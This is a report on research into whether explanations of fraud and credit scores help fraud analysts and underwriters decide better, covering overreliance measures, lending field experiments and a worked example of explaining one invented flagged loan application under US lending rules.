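Each condition had 500 payments and a fraud rate of 15%, so it included only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught about 37 of them with the score alone and 29 with SHAP. If the cases are treated as independent, a 95% confidence interval for SHAP's effect runs from about 27 percentage points fewer frauds caught to 5 points more. The results are therefore consistent with a small benefit from SHAP, but also with a much larger harm.

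An experiment would need around 1,600 frauds in each condition to reliably detect a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of frauds caught. At this fraud rate, that means more than 10,000 payments per condition, which would take about 140 hours to review at 50 seconds each. A large fraud team could manage this within its normal work, but three people taking part in an experiment could not.

Amarasinghe and colleagues calculated statistical power only for decision time, not for regret, the measure they considered most important. For decision time, power was about 90% for the effect of the score and almost 70% for the effect of explanations. They also varied the assumed costs, for instance by making a missed fraud cost from one to six times its value, and no combination produced a significant difference. The result therefore doesn't depend on the chosen costs, but the small number of frauds remains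 a limitation.

The study had only three analysts, and including more payments would not make up for that. The slowdown remained after the researchers adjusted for differences among the analysts, but that adjustment can't show how a fourth would react. In interviews, one analyst said she stopped using explanations that made no sense to her, while another double-checked them. If reactions vary this much among three colleagues, the average for another team could be quite different.

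All three also saw the conditions in the same order, starting with the data alone, so practice or boredom could explain some of the differences. The lack of feedback could also explain some of them, because in their normal work the analysts regularly learn which decisions were wrong.

### No effect or no new information?

A null result could mean that explanations of this type are useless to analysts, or that the ones tested repeated what was already on the screen. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes distinguishing the two by working out how much an explanation could improve a decision beyond what people already achieve without it.

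One paper reanalysed two experiments in which people judged texts with help from AI. Explanations improved decisions about whether hotel reviews were fake, but did little to help people judge whether product reviews were positive. The reanalysis found that the explanations for product reviews contained hardly any useful information that participants weren't already using, so displaying them differently could not have made them much more helpful.

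The fraud experiments look more like the second case. The analysts could already see the addresses, items, device and card history, and the explanation highlighted six features of the same payment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect the model relied on the same signals as the analysts. Random features gave similar results, which is consistent with this, but the experiments included too few frauds to prove it.

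In the invented application, the reason "phone number used on four other applications" gives the reviewer something new to check if her screen shows only the phone number. If the screen already shows the count, she learns only that the model used it. A lender can cheaply test whether reasons add anything by having reviewers decide a sample of cases without explanations, then checking whether the reasons would have exposed any of their mistakes.

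The analysts' own requests are consistent with this. They wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with their team's past decisions and how accurate earlier explanations had been, neither of which is in the payment record. One also asked for all the important details in one window to avoid scrolling, which could save time but would add no information.

### Since 2025

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how well fraud or money-laundering investigators decide with and without explanations. The newer studies mostly collect opinions.

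*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for finding money mules at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The bank first showed analysts charts of SHAP values, which they found slow to read. It then had a language model turn the ten largest SHAP values into a short text, and the analysts said this made it easier to judge whether an alert was plausible.

In the first month of live use, three analysts confirmed 89% of alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules. The increase does not show that the texts helped, because the new model also flagged different customers. The same analysts read the texts and decided which alerts to confirm, so persuasive texts could raise the figure without the analysts catching more mules. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations led people to follow the AI more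 often, largely when it was wrong, and their accuracy did not improve.

Zhang and colleagues checked the quality of the texts on 20 alerts, all of them confirmed mules. It is still unknown how the texts describe innocent customers, for whom a convincing list of red flags would do the most damage. The bank could find out by hiding the text for a random half of its alerts. At 302 alerts a month, about 33 of them false, collecting some 200 innocent customers in each half would take a year.

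Two other studies also relied on ratings:

- In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred explanations that traced a path between transactions to lists of features.
- In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators estimated that AI-written drafts of suspicious activity reports would save 61% of their time.

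Gonzalez and Amo have announced an experiment that varies a fraud model's accuracy and whether the model comes with an explanation, but they plan to measure trust.

Larger trials are possible. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) randomly assigned 167 security analysts to different conditions for sorting queues of 25 suspicious emails. One group saw an AI agent's verdicts with brief reasons and a statement of how often such verdicts were correct. That group also received its emails in a different order from the control group, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the reasons. A fraud team could copy the random assignment and change only the explanation.

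The reviewer's job is changing. The system in *Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery* (2026) looks for business accounts that criminals have taken over. An AI agent gathers evidence on each account in about three minutes, and software then decides. People review only some of the managed accounts, where wrongly acting against a real business would do the most harm. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) also includes a policy for sending some cases to people and resolving the rest automatically. A reviewer in such a system starts from evidence an agent has collected, and the experiments with six coloured features did not test how well people judge such evidence.

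## Evidence from underwriters and loan officers

Some experiments with lending staff used real loans that borrowers later repaid or failed to repay, which is an advantage over the fraud experiments. Results from the lending experiments are also more favorable to explanations, at least under certain conditions.

### Loan evaluators at a microlender

Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang ran a field experiment with a large microloan company in China. They varied how much the evaluators knew about each applicant, whether a model helped them, and whether the model's output came with an explanation. *Better together* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2025) reports that the short version of an application had 12 items, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders. The long version added about 60 more, including online purchases, phone use and visits to shopping centres and hospitals.

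| Who decided | Information | Default rate |
|---|---|---|
| The company before it introduced AI | Not specified | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone | Long version | 10.6% |
| The model alone | Long version | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the model and its explanations | Long version | 3.1% |

Lu and Zhang report in *1 + 1 > 2?* that most of the improvement came from the model. The evaluators prevented about two more defaults per 100 loans when they had both the long version and the explanations. With just one of the two, they did not improve on the model's own decisions.

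They attribute the gain to rethinking. When an explanation drew attention to an unfamiliar feature, evaluators connected it with facts they had overlooked, which sometimes exposed a mistake by the model. For example, the model relied heavily on online gaming, which is more common among men, and so treated men and women differently. Evaluators narrowed that gap when they reconsidered.

A lender can also lower its default rate by approving fewer people, and the business school's article gives no approval rates. The 3.1% alone therefore doesn't show that the evaluators chose better borrowers, although Lu and Zhang report that the evaluators' predictions became more accurate.

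### When overruling the model helped

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) examined cases in which evaluators and an algorithm disagreed. Their field experiment also compared limited with rich information, and hidden with visible reasons. People and the algorithm together did better than either alone, and the size of the improvement varied across the four combinations of information and reasons.

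In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that showing evaluators the reasons hardly changed how often they overruled the algorithm, but it did change which cases they overruled. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones, so a change in overall strictness can't explain the result. Disagreeing with the algorithm too often made decisions worse.

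The useful overrides came mostly when the factors the algorithm highlighted seemed inconsistent with each other. When an evaluator's opinion merely differed from the algorithm's output, the result was more disagreement but no better decisions.

The invented loan application contains a contradiction of this kind, because the new account (B) may explain the missing payroll deposits (C). A reviewer needs to see both reasons to discount C. The score of 720 alone, or the phrase "income higher than payroll deposits" alone, would not be enough.

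### Information from outside the file

Loan officers can also learn information that is not in any model's data, for example from a conversation with a business owner. Researchers call this soft information. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* examines a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendations when they collected and used more soft information, and less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms. The size of the gain is an estimate, because nobody observed what the AI's recommendations would have earned by themselves.

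LendingClub, a US online lender, randomly selects some borrowers for staff to verify. *Second Opinions* compares borrowers whose credit profiles looked identical and finds that those who went through verification paid higher interest rates. The staff's adjustments also predicted who would default, beyond what the AI had predicted. The researchers conclude that the staff had identified hidden risk, although a higher rate can itself push a borrower into default.

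Neither study tested explanations, but an older one suggests how they might be used. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers treated conspicuous figures in a file as red flags and used them to decide where to ask for more soft information. A list of reasons beside a fraud score could work the same way, and its value would then depend on the phone calls and document requests that follow. The retailer's fraud analysts had little opportunity for such follow-up in the experiments, where they judged each payment in about a minute.

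Scores can also affect how hard people work. *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013) reports a randomised trial at a bank in which credit committees put more effort into difficult applications once scores were available.

### How an explanation changes later decisions

At the microlender, explanations made people overrule a model more selectively. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) reports an online experiment in which explanations led people to overrule a model when it was right.

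Each of the 607 participants, all members of the public, decided repeatedly whether to invest 10 units with a borrower. The investor got back 20 units if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise, so investing made sense if the chance of repayment was above 50%. Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as patience and competitiveness. They made 10 decisions without help, 20 with a model's prediction, and then the first 10 again without help. In half of the design, the only difference between participants was whether they also saw LIME attributions for the ten traits. Nobody learned during the experiment whether a borrower had repaid.

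| Share of decisions that were right | Before, no help | With the model | Afterwards, no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Prediction and LIME | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The explanations harmed decisions mainly by leading participants to give too much weight to borrowers' competitiveness. Participants already suspected that competitive people would not repay, and LIME showed the trait counting against them. The explanations more than tripled the weight participants gave it. When the model predicted that one of the most competitive borrowers would repay, participants with explanations refused to invest 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for those who saw only the prediction. Nearly all of these predictions were correct, judging by the accuracy figures. The predictions already reflected competitiveness, and participants counted it again.

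In the final round, without the model, participants who had seen explanations still gave competitiveness about two and a half times its original weight. Participants had considered agreeableness the most important trait, but LIME showed that it hardly mattered. They relied on it less while the explanations were on the screen, then went back to their old view.

Bauer and colleagues repeated the test using SHAP values as the explanations, with 153 German property professionals who estimated the asking prices of flats. The professionals' beliefs about how much a balcony or a location adds to the price moved by an average of €299 per square metre with explanations and €165 with predictions alone. Their beliefs moved about 50% further towards SHAP values that agreed with the direction of their prior belief. Beliefs they had held with little confidence did not show this bias. The new beliefs also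 affected a later estimate for Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market.

A fraud reviewer who sees "new bank account" beside hundreds of scores might start to distrust new accounts in files that the model never scored. The effect would probably be stronger if she already distrusted them. A lender can check for this by comparing her decisions on unscored files before and after introducing explanations.

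Laypeople judging unfamiliar personality traits don't represent trained evaluators well, which may explain some of the difference between their results and the microlender's. The property professionals' beliefs also changed, so expertise doesn't prevent the effect, but their task didn't involve deciding whether to refuse a borrower.

### What staff ask for

Much less is known about what underwriters want from an explanation. No published survey appears to have asked them to choose among exact values, comparisons with other applicants, links to source records and a suggested next step. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2026) comes closest, with interviews of twenty finance professionals. They argue that the usual picture of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability is too simple, because regulation, budgets and response times also limit which methods a firm can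 use. For example, an explanation that takes three minutes to calculate is too slow for an underwriter with a customer on the phone.

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Credit where credit is due* (2025) tested several ways to explain a credit decision, but it tested them on consumers.

The five fraud experts at Achmea are still the most informative group for insurance. They overlooked the disagreements between the displays, which a company would not have learned by asking only which display they liked.

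Preferences are a weak guide to performance more generally. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, 20 of which collected ratings such as trust, confidence or usefulness. They warn that such ratings do not show whether people follow the right advice, since someone can trust a system just because it agrees with them. The retailer's fraud analysts are an example, since they felt most confident with the method that had the highest losses.

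### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means following a model when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. The simplest measure of overreliance is the share of wrong recommendations that a person accepts, but this includes mistakes they would have made anyway.

Raees and Papangelis describe a newer approach, in which people first decide alone, then see the advice and may change their answer. Suppose a reviewer judges 100 past cases this way, and the model is wrong about 20 of them:

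| Model's advice | Her first answer | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 12 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |

By the simple measure, her overreliance is 11 out of 20, or 55%. The model talked her out of a correct answer in only three of those cases. The newer measures keep the two groups apart:

$$\text{relative self-reliance}=\frac{9}{12}=75\%,\qquad \text{relative AI reliance}=\frac{15}{20}=75\%$$

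The first is how often she kept a correct answer against wrong advice, and the second is how often she gave up a wrong answer for correct advice. Her final accuracy is 84%, higher than the model's 80% and the 72% she scored on her own. A manager who saw only the 55% would think the model was doing harm.

Most of the 22 experiments made people commit to an answer before seeing the model's output. This can itself reduce overreliance, so these experiments may show less overreliance than a lender would see when the score is on the screen from the start.

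Overreliance is harder to measure with a fraud score, because a score of 720 sends a case to a reviewer without recommending a decision. If the reviewer treats the score as advice to decline, that advice will be wrong for most cases in a queue where 13% are fraudulent, as in the account-opening example. The lender first has to decide what counts as "following" the score.

### Do explanations reduce it?

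The largest recent syntheses measure people's performance, which is related to overreliance but not the same. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people sorted cases into two categories. AI advice with explanations improved accuracy by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help, but by 0.09 compared with AI advice alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, an improvement of 0.09 is about one percentage point.

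Even this gain may be overstated, since it was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies with a low risk of bias, but 0.28 in those with a high risk. The gain did not differ significantly between attributions, counterfactuals and similar examples. Explanations could still have reduced overreliance if they also made people reject more good advice, since the two effects would cancel out in the accuracy figures.

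Raees and Papangelis looked at reliance directly but did not pool the results. They list attributions, examples and displays of the AI's uncertainty among the interventions with no effect, and report that second opinions and cognitive forcing helped. Cognitive forcing interrupts automatic agreement, for instance by hiding the AI's answer until the user has given her own. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

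The best explanation for the mixed record comes from a set of five studies with 731 participants, also cited in *AI Watchdog*. Explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. Links to sources have a similar advantage. In research described in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026), clickable sources helped people accept correct suggestions and reject incorrect ones, whereas explanations raised trust in both.

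A link to the four other applications with the same phone number lets a reviewer see within a minute whether they came from one family, whereas a bar showing that the number contributed 315 points gives her nothing to check. No one seems to have compared the two designs with underwriters, but the evidence favours the link.

Feedback may matter as much as design. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis, which had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Only ten of the studies gave participants feedback on the correct answers in any condition. When people had explanations but no such feedback, the combination did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback,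 it did 0.30 better, although the uncertainty range for that estimate includes zero.

None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the results. Still, participants in Bauer and colleagues' study got explanations without feedback and did worse.

### From bad loans to fraud

These findings should be applied to fraud scores with care. *Do people appropriately rely on AI advice?* (2026) criticises research on reliance for rarely reproducing realistic decisions, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices. The lending studies avoid that weakness, but predicting whether a borrower will repay is a different problem from detecting someone who is trying to deceive the lender.

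What an evaluator learns about income and repayment will probably still hold next year, but fraudsters adapt, and a fraud ring can change its phone numbers next week. The lasting change in beliefs that Bauer and colleagues found would then leave reviewers looking for outdated fraud patterns. Soft information is also less dependable for detecting fraud, because practised fraudsters, unlike honest applicants, prepare for the phone call.

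Feedback is slower and less complete. *Inclusive FinTech Lending via Contrastive Learning and Domain Adaptation* (2023) describes a lender whose loans typically run for three to eight months and count as defaults once a payment is 90 days late. Within about a year, the lender knows how each loan it made turned out. A fraud team may never learn whether an applicant it refused was honest, and it may write off some successful frauds as ordinary bad debts. If explanations help mainly when people can learn from outcomes, fraud reviewers will probably benefit less from them. A lender could partly compensate by adding old cases with confirmed outcomes to the queue and telling reviewers the answers soon afterwards. It could also use those cases to measure overreliance, which requires knowing the outcomes.

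Mistakes also harm different people. The microlender's main result was its default rate, and a fraud team could produce an equally impressive figure by refusing almost everyone it suspected. With a fraud rate of 1%, nearly all the people at risk from such a policy are honest. They would lose the loan, and the lender might also report them to the authorities without being allowed to tell them. An experiment on explanations for fraud staff should therefore count the honest applicants refused as well as the frauds missed, and follow up at least some refusals to find out which applicants were honest.

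## A complete explanation of one flagged application

In this invented example, the loan application scored 720, inside the lender's review band of 600 to 800, so an underwriter has to decide what to do with it. She did not build the model and has never heard of Shapley values. The applicant states an income of $4,800 a month from a food company, and his new bank account has received no pay yet.

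### A poor version

The quickest way to explain the score is to print the model's output:

```
1  ALERT: application 72% likely to be FRAUDULENT
2  ph_cnt_30d  = 4      SHAP +315
3  acct_age_d  = 9      SHAP +210
4  inc_dep_gap = 4800   SHAP +75
5  Three fraud indicators found. Recommend decline.
```

Line 1 treats a score of 720 out of 1,000 as a 72% probability of fraud. At this lender, 30 of the last 100 applications that staff reviewed near this score were confirmed frauds, so the line overstates the risk by a factor of more than two. Calling the application "fraudulent" also prejudges the question the underwriter is supposed to investigate. *Mortgage Fraud Prevention*, guidance from the US mortgage finance company Fannie Mae, warns that one or more red flags in a file do not necessarily mean fraudulent intent, although several may signal a fraudulent transaction.

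On line 2, the underwriter has to guess that "ph_cnt_30d" counts applications with the same phone number. Even if she guesses correctly, she can't tell whether four is unusual, and she can't open the four applications. The line also leaves out the reference group, so she may well take 315 as a measure of how suspicious the phone number is.

Line 3 contains a fact that anyone can understand after decoding the variable name. But it omits the source, which matters because a date from the bank deserves more trust than one the applicant typed.

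No pay has arrived because the account is nine days old, so line 4 mostly repeats line 3. But line 4 makes it look as if the applicant invented his whole income.

Line 5 counts that repetition as a third indicator. It then recommends refusing the applicant, although most applications near this score were not confirmed as fraud. If the underwriter copies the recommendation into her notes, the lender will have no record of her own reasoning.

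### A version the underwriter can use

The same case takes about 180 words:

Application 48213 scored 720 out of 1,000 and needs a fraud check, as do all applications scoring from 600 to 800. The score does not measure ability to repay. Of the last 100 applications reviewed near this score, 30 were confirmed frauds. Two findings raised the score, the first slightly more than the second. The phone number appears on 4 other applications in 30 days (usual: 0), none of them a confirmed fraud (*our records: open all 4*). The bank account is 9 days old (usual: 6 years) and has received no pay yet, although the stated income is $4,800 a month (*bank data: open*). With either finding alone, the score would have been under 600. In the applicant's favor, the passport check passed and the address has matched the credit file since 2019. There may also be innocent explanations: the phone number may be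 an employer's switchboard, and the applicant may have changed banks and not reached payday. The model does not include pay slips, other bank accounts or the phone number's owner. The next checks are to call the employer on an independently found number and to request two pay slips and a statement from the previous account. This explanation uses data from November 23, 2026 and model 4.2, and "usual" refers to applications approved in the past year.

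The explanation opens with what the score is for, because an underwriter mostly judges whether people can repay and could easily use the 720 for that too. The figure of 30 in 100 covers scores from 700 to 740. With only 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 40%, so a decimal place would be misleading. The 30 are described as "confirmed" because the lender can't be sure that the other 70 were all genuine, since it refused some of them.

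Each reason has a value, a usual value and a link to its source. The usual values should come from the same reference group as the attributions. Otherwise, a feature could rank first because its value is rare among people who narrowly passed, but look ordinary next to a usual value taken from all customers.

Regulators recognise a shared phone number as a warning sign. BankersOnline's *Regulation V* reproduces the official examples of red flags for identity theft, which include a phone number that also appears on a fraudulent application and one that unusually many other people have submitted. A match with a known fraud is much more serious, so the explanation makes clear that none of the four matching applications is a known fraud.

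The text ranks the reasons but leaves out the points. When the new account and the income gap are grouped, the two reasons are only 30 points apart, and a different reference group could reverse their order, so "slightly more" is the strongest claim the analyst should make. The sentence about either reason alone is based on scores the software has already produced, 320 with only the phone number and 290 with only the other two features. From this sentence, the underwriter can see that if she can explain one reason, the other would not have been enough to flag the application.

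All three attributions are positive, so nothing in the model's output favours the applicant. The passport and address checks come from elsewhere in the file, and they deserve limited weight because someone using a stolen identity would probably give the victim's address. The lender should also show the results of the same checks for every applicant, whether the results are favourable or not. An analyst who chose the checks case by case could make anyone look better or worse.

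Innocent explanations are the riskiest part to write. It is safer for the fraud team to prepare them in advance for each reason, using cases that reviewers have cleared, than to have a language model write new ones for every file. The underwriter should be able to confirm or rule out each explanation. Otherwise, underwriters could use it to justify approving any applicant.

The underwriter can use the list of what the model leaves out to see where she can learn something new. A lender that bought its model may need the developer's help to write this list. From January 1, 2027, a Colorado law requires developers of the systems it covers to give their customers a statement of intended uses, the known limitations, and instructions for human review.

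The suggested checks follow from the gaps. Fannie Mae's *Best practices for income and employment verifications* requires lenders to investigate discrepancies but lets them choose the method, and advises them to view the information as a whole. The underwriter should find the employer's phone number herself, because a fraudster who invents an employer can also supply a number that an accomplice will answer.

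The date matters because both reasons could change within days, for example if the applicant's pay arrives. The model version matters because an update could make the figure of 30 in 100 outdated. Colorado's law also requires developers to tell lenders about material updates.

### Evidence, law and judgment

The parts of the text do not all have the same support:

| Part | Main basis | Details |
|---|---|---|
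| Purpose of the score | Law | Colorado requires human reviewers to have enough information to understand an output's intended use |
| Outcomes of past cases | Evidence | The lender's own records, though experiments with fraud analysts have not tested this line |
| Facts with links to records | Evidence and law | In other tasks, people relied less on wrong advice when checking it was easy; Colorado's reviewers must consider primary evidence |
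| Usual values | Judgment | Without them, a reader may not know that nine days is short |
| Rough order, no points | Evidence | Simulated refusals showed that the order depends on the reference group |
| Facts that point the other way | Judgment | Most applicants near this score were not confirmed frauds, so the underwriter often has to clear people |
| Innocent explanations | Judgment | Based on cases that reviewers have cleared |
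| What the model lacks | Law | Colorado's reviewers need to understand the output's material limitations |
| Next checks | Judgment | Industry practice, with some support from studies in which lending staff used information from outside the file |
| Date and version | Law | Lenders have to keep records of their decisions |

Colorado's requirements may not apply to a score that only triggers a fraud check, and they don't apply in most other places. For many lenders, they are only a useful checklist. Nobody has tested the complete text on underwriters, and in the experiments with fraud analysts, lists of features alone produced no reliable gain. A lender that adopts the text should first try it on half of its cases.

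### Four tests for every reason

A reason belongs on the underwriter's screen if it is true of the record, it moved the score, the underwriter can check it, and it is lawful to use. The first three rows below are the real reasons. The others are plausible, but each fails one test. For the last row, we assume the lender is trying out a version of the model that also looks up the name a phone number is listed under.

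| Candidate reason | True of the record? | Moved the score? | Can the reader check it? | Lawful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number on 4 other applications | Yes | Yes: 290 without it | Yes | Yes |
| Bank account 9 days old | Yes | Yes: 400 without it | Yes | Yes |
| No pay received yet; stated income $4,800 | Yes | Yes: 620 without it | Yes | Yes, for wages |
| Phone number linked to 4 frauds | **No** | Yes, through the count | Yes | Yes |
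| Application sent at 2 a.m. | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Phone network risk is high | Yes | Yes, through the count | **No** | Yes |
| Phone number not listed in applicant's name | Yes | Yes, in the trial version | Yes | **No** |

"Linked to 4 frauds" is inaccurate because nobody has confirmed fraud in any of the four applications. Placeholder values, like those Collaris and colleagues found in the insurer's data, can also produce false reasons. If this applicant's bank had supplied no opening date and the lender's software had stored a zero, the screen would show an account opened today, and the false zero would have raised the score. The analyst therefore has to compare the reason with the bank's record, because the model's input would contain the same zero.

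The applicant did apply at 2 a.m., but the score is still 720 when the analyst changes the time to noon. If the underwriter still finds the hour suspicious, she should record it in her notes as her own reason. When either of two inputs can trigger the same penalty, the analyst should change them together as well as separately.

"Phone network risk is high" describes the same feature as the first row but leaves out everything the underwriter could look up. The analyst only has to rewrite the phrase.

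The last candidate conflicts with Regulation B, which does not let a lender consider whether an applicant for consumer credit has a telephone listing in his name. The reason seems to fit this case because a company's switchboard would not be listed under an employee's name. The lender may consider whether there is a telephone in the applicant's home. FDIC's *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of a manual for bank examiners, presents the ban on considering listings as a rule about evaluating creditworthiness, so a lender might argue that a fraud check is different. The current text of the provision, which the legal database Lexaris carries, contains no such limit. The lender has to remove the listing from the model's inputs and score the application again, because the model would still use the listing if the lender only deleted the reason from the screen.

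Feature C passes the legal test for this applicant but might fail it for a pensioner. Regulation B also prohibits lenders from discounting income because it comes from a pension or part-time work. If the model compares stated income with only payroll deposits, a pensioner will show a large gap even though their pension arrives every month. The lender should count pension payments as deposits.

The legal test also depends on the type of loan. Although Regulation B no longer has an effects test, Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* notes that lenders can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws for criteria that disadvantage one group more than others. A phone count that mostly flags large households sharing one number could therefore create more legal risk in a mortgage application than in this one.

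### The underwriter confirms the switchboard

The underwriter finds the food company's number in the state business register, and it matches the number on the application. She calls and asks the receptionist for the payroll office, which confirms that the applicant works there. The four other applications all list the same employer, but with different home addresses and bank accounts.

The shared employer would not have been enough by itself, because a fraud ring could put the same fictitious company on all five forms. The call is better evidence because she got the number from an independent source.

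How much better depends on how often frauds pass the same check. Suppose an independent call confirms the employer's number in 40% of the genuine cases near this score and 5% of the frauds. Treat all 70 unconfirmed cases as genuine. Out of 100 applications, 28 genuine ones and 1.5 frauds would then pass, so the chance of fraud after the call is

$$\frac{30\times 0.05}{30\times 0.05+70\times 0.40}=\frac{1.5}{29.5}\approx 5\%$$

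The 30 in 100 on her screen is for cases that nobody has checked yet, so it no longer applies to this one. A lender could estimate the two percentages from its reviewers' notes if the reviewers record which checks they made and what they found.

The applicant also sends two pay slips for $4,800 a month and a statement from his previous account that shows regular pay. The underwriter approves the loan and writes:

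> The phone number is the employer's switchboard. I found it in the business register and called on November 24. Payroll confirmed the applicant's employment. The pay slips and old bank statement match the stated income. I approved the application.

The score on file should stay at 720 because the phone count was correct. The lender could mark the number as a switchboard so that the next employee who applies is not flagged for it. The lender should still run the other checks, since a fraudster who learned of the exemption could put that number on an application.

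The customer does not need a letter of reasons. According to the CFPB's commentary, a lender can notify an applicant of approval simply by giving him the money.

### The lender cannot verify the income

Now suppose the call goes just as well, but the payroll office will not confirm what the applicant earns. He sends two pay slips with round figures and no deductions, but no statement from his previous account. Fannie Mae lists both features of the pay slips as common red flags. The underwriter still does not know his income, though the red flags don't prove that he forged anything. She asks him once more for documents, receives none, and declines the loan because she cannot tell whether he could repay it.

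Income is the only thing that differs between the two outcomes. The underwriter cleared the phone number in both, and she approved the loan when the documents supported his income. The refusal should therefore name income first:

> We cannot approve your loan application for these reasons:
>
> 1. We could not verify your income. The documents we received did not confirm the $4,800 a month on your application.
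> 2. Your bank account was new and showed no payroll deposits.
>
> You are welcome to apply again with a tax return or bank statements that show your income.

The second reason is included because a refusal from the review band may also need reasons from the score. It also applies to the decision itself, since an older account with regular deposits could have confirmed the income on its own. The phone number raised the score most, but the underwriter had explained it before she decided, so naming it would mislead the customer. The commentary leaves open whether a lender may omit such a factor, so the lender should get legal advice before doing so routinely.

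The law requires the list of reasons. The sentence about applying again is a judgment call, included to give an honest applicant something to do next.

CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* reproduces the CFPB's sample letters, of which Form C-2 fits this case. It has a line for income that "could not be verified", which is accurate because the underwriter tried to verify it. Form C-3 is for refusals by a scoring system and tells the applicant that he did not score enough points for approval. That would be false here, because his score of 720 led to a review by a person, who then refused the application. Both forms also have a section on outside sources, which the lender needs to complete if it relied on data from a credit bureau or similar company.

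If the applicant had sent no documents and the lender could not decide without them, the lender could instead have used the letter in CFPB's *Sample Form C-6* (2022), which sets a deadline for supplying the missing information.

The letter mentions neither fraud nor the 720, and its wording should stay the same if the pay slips lead the lender to file a suspicious activity report. The underwriter's note can be more detailed, but it should not mention the report either:

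> I cleared the phone number, which is the employer's switchboard. I called it on November 24, but payroll would not confirm the applicant's pay. Two pay slips had round figures and no deductions, and there was no statement from the previous account. I declined the application because the income was not verified.
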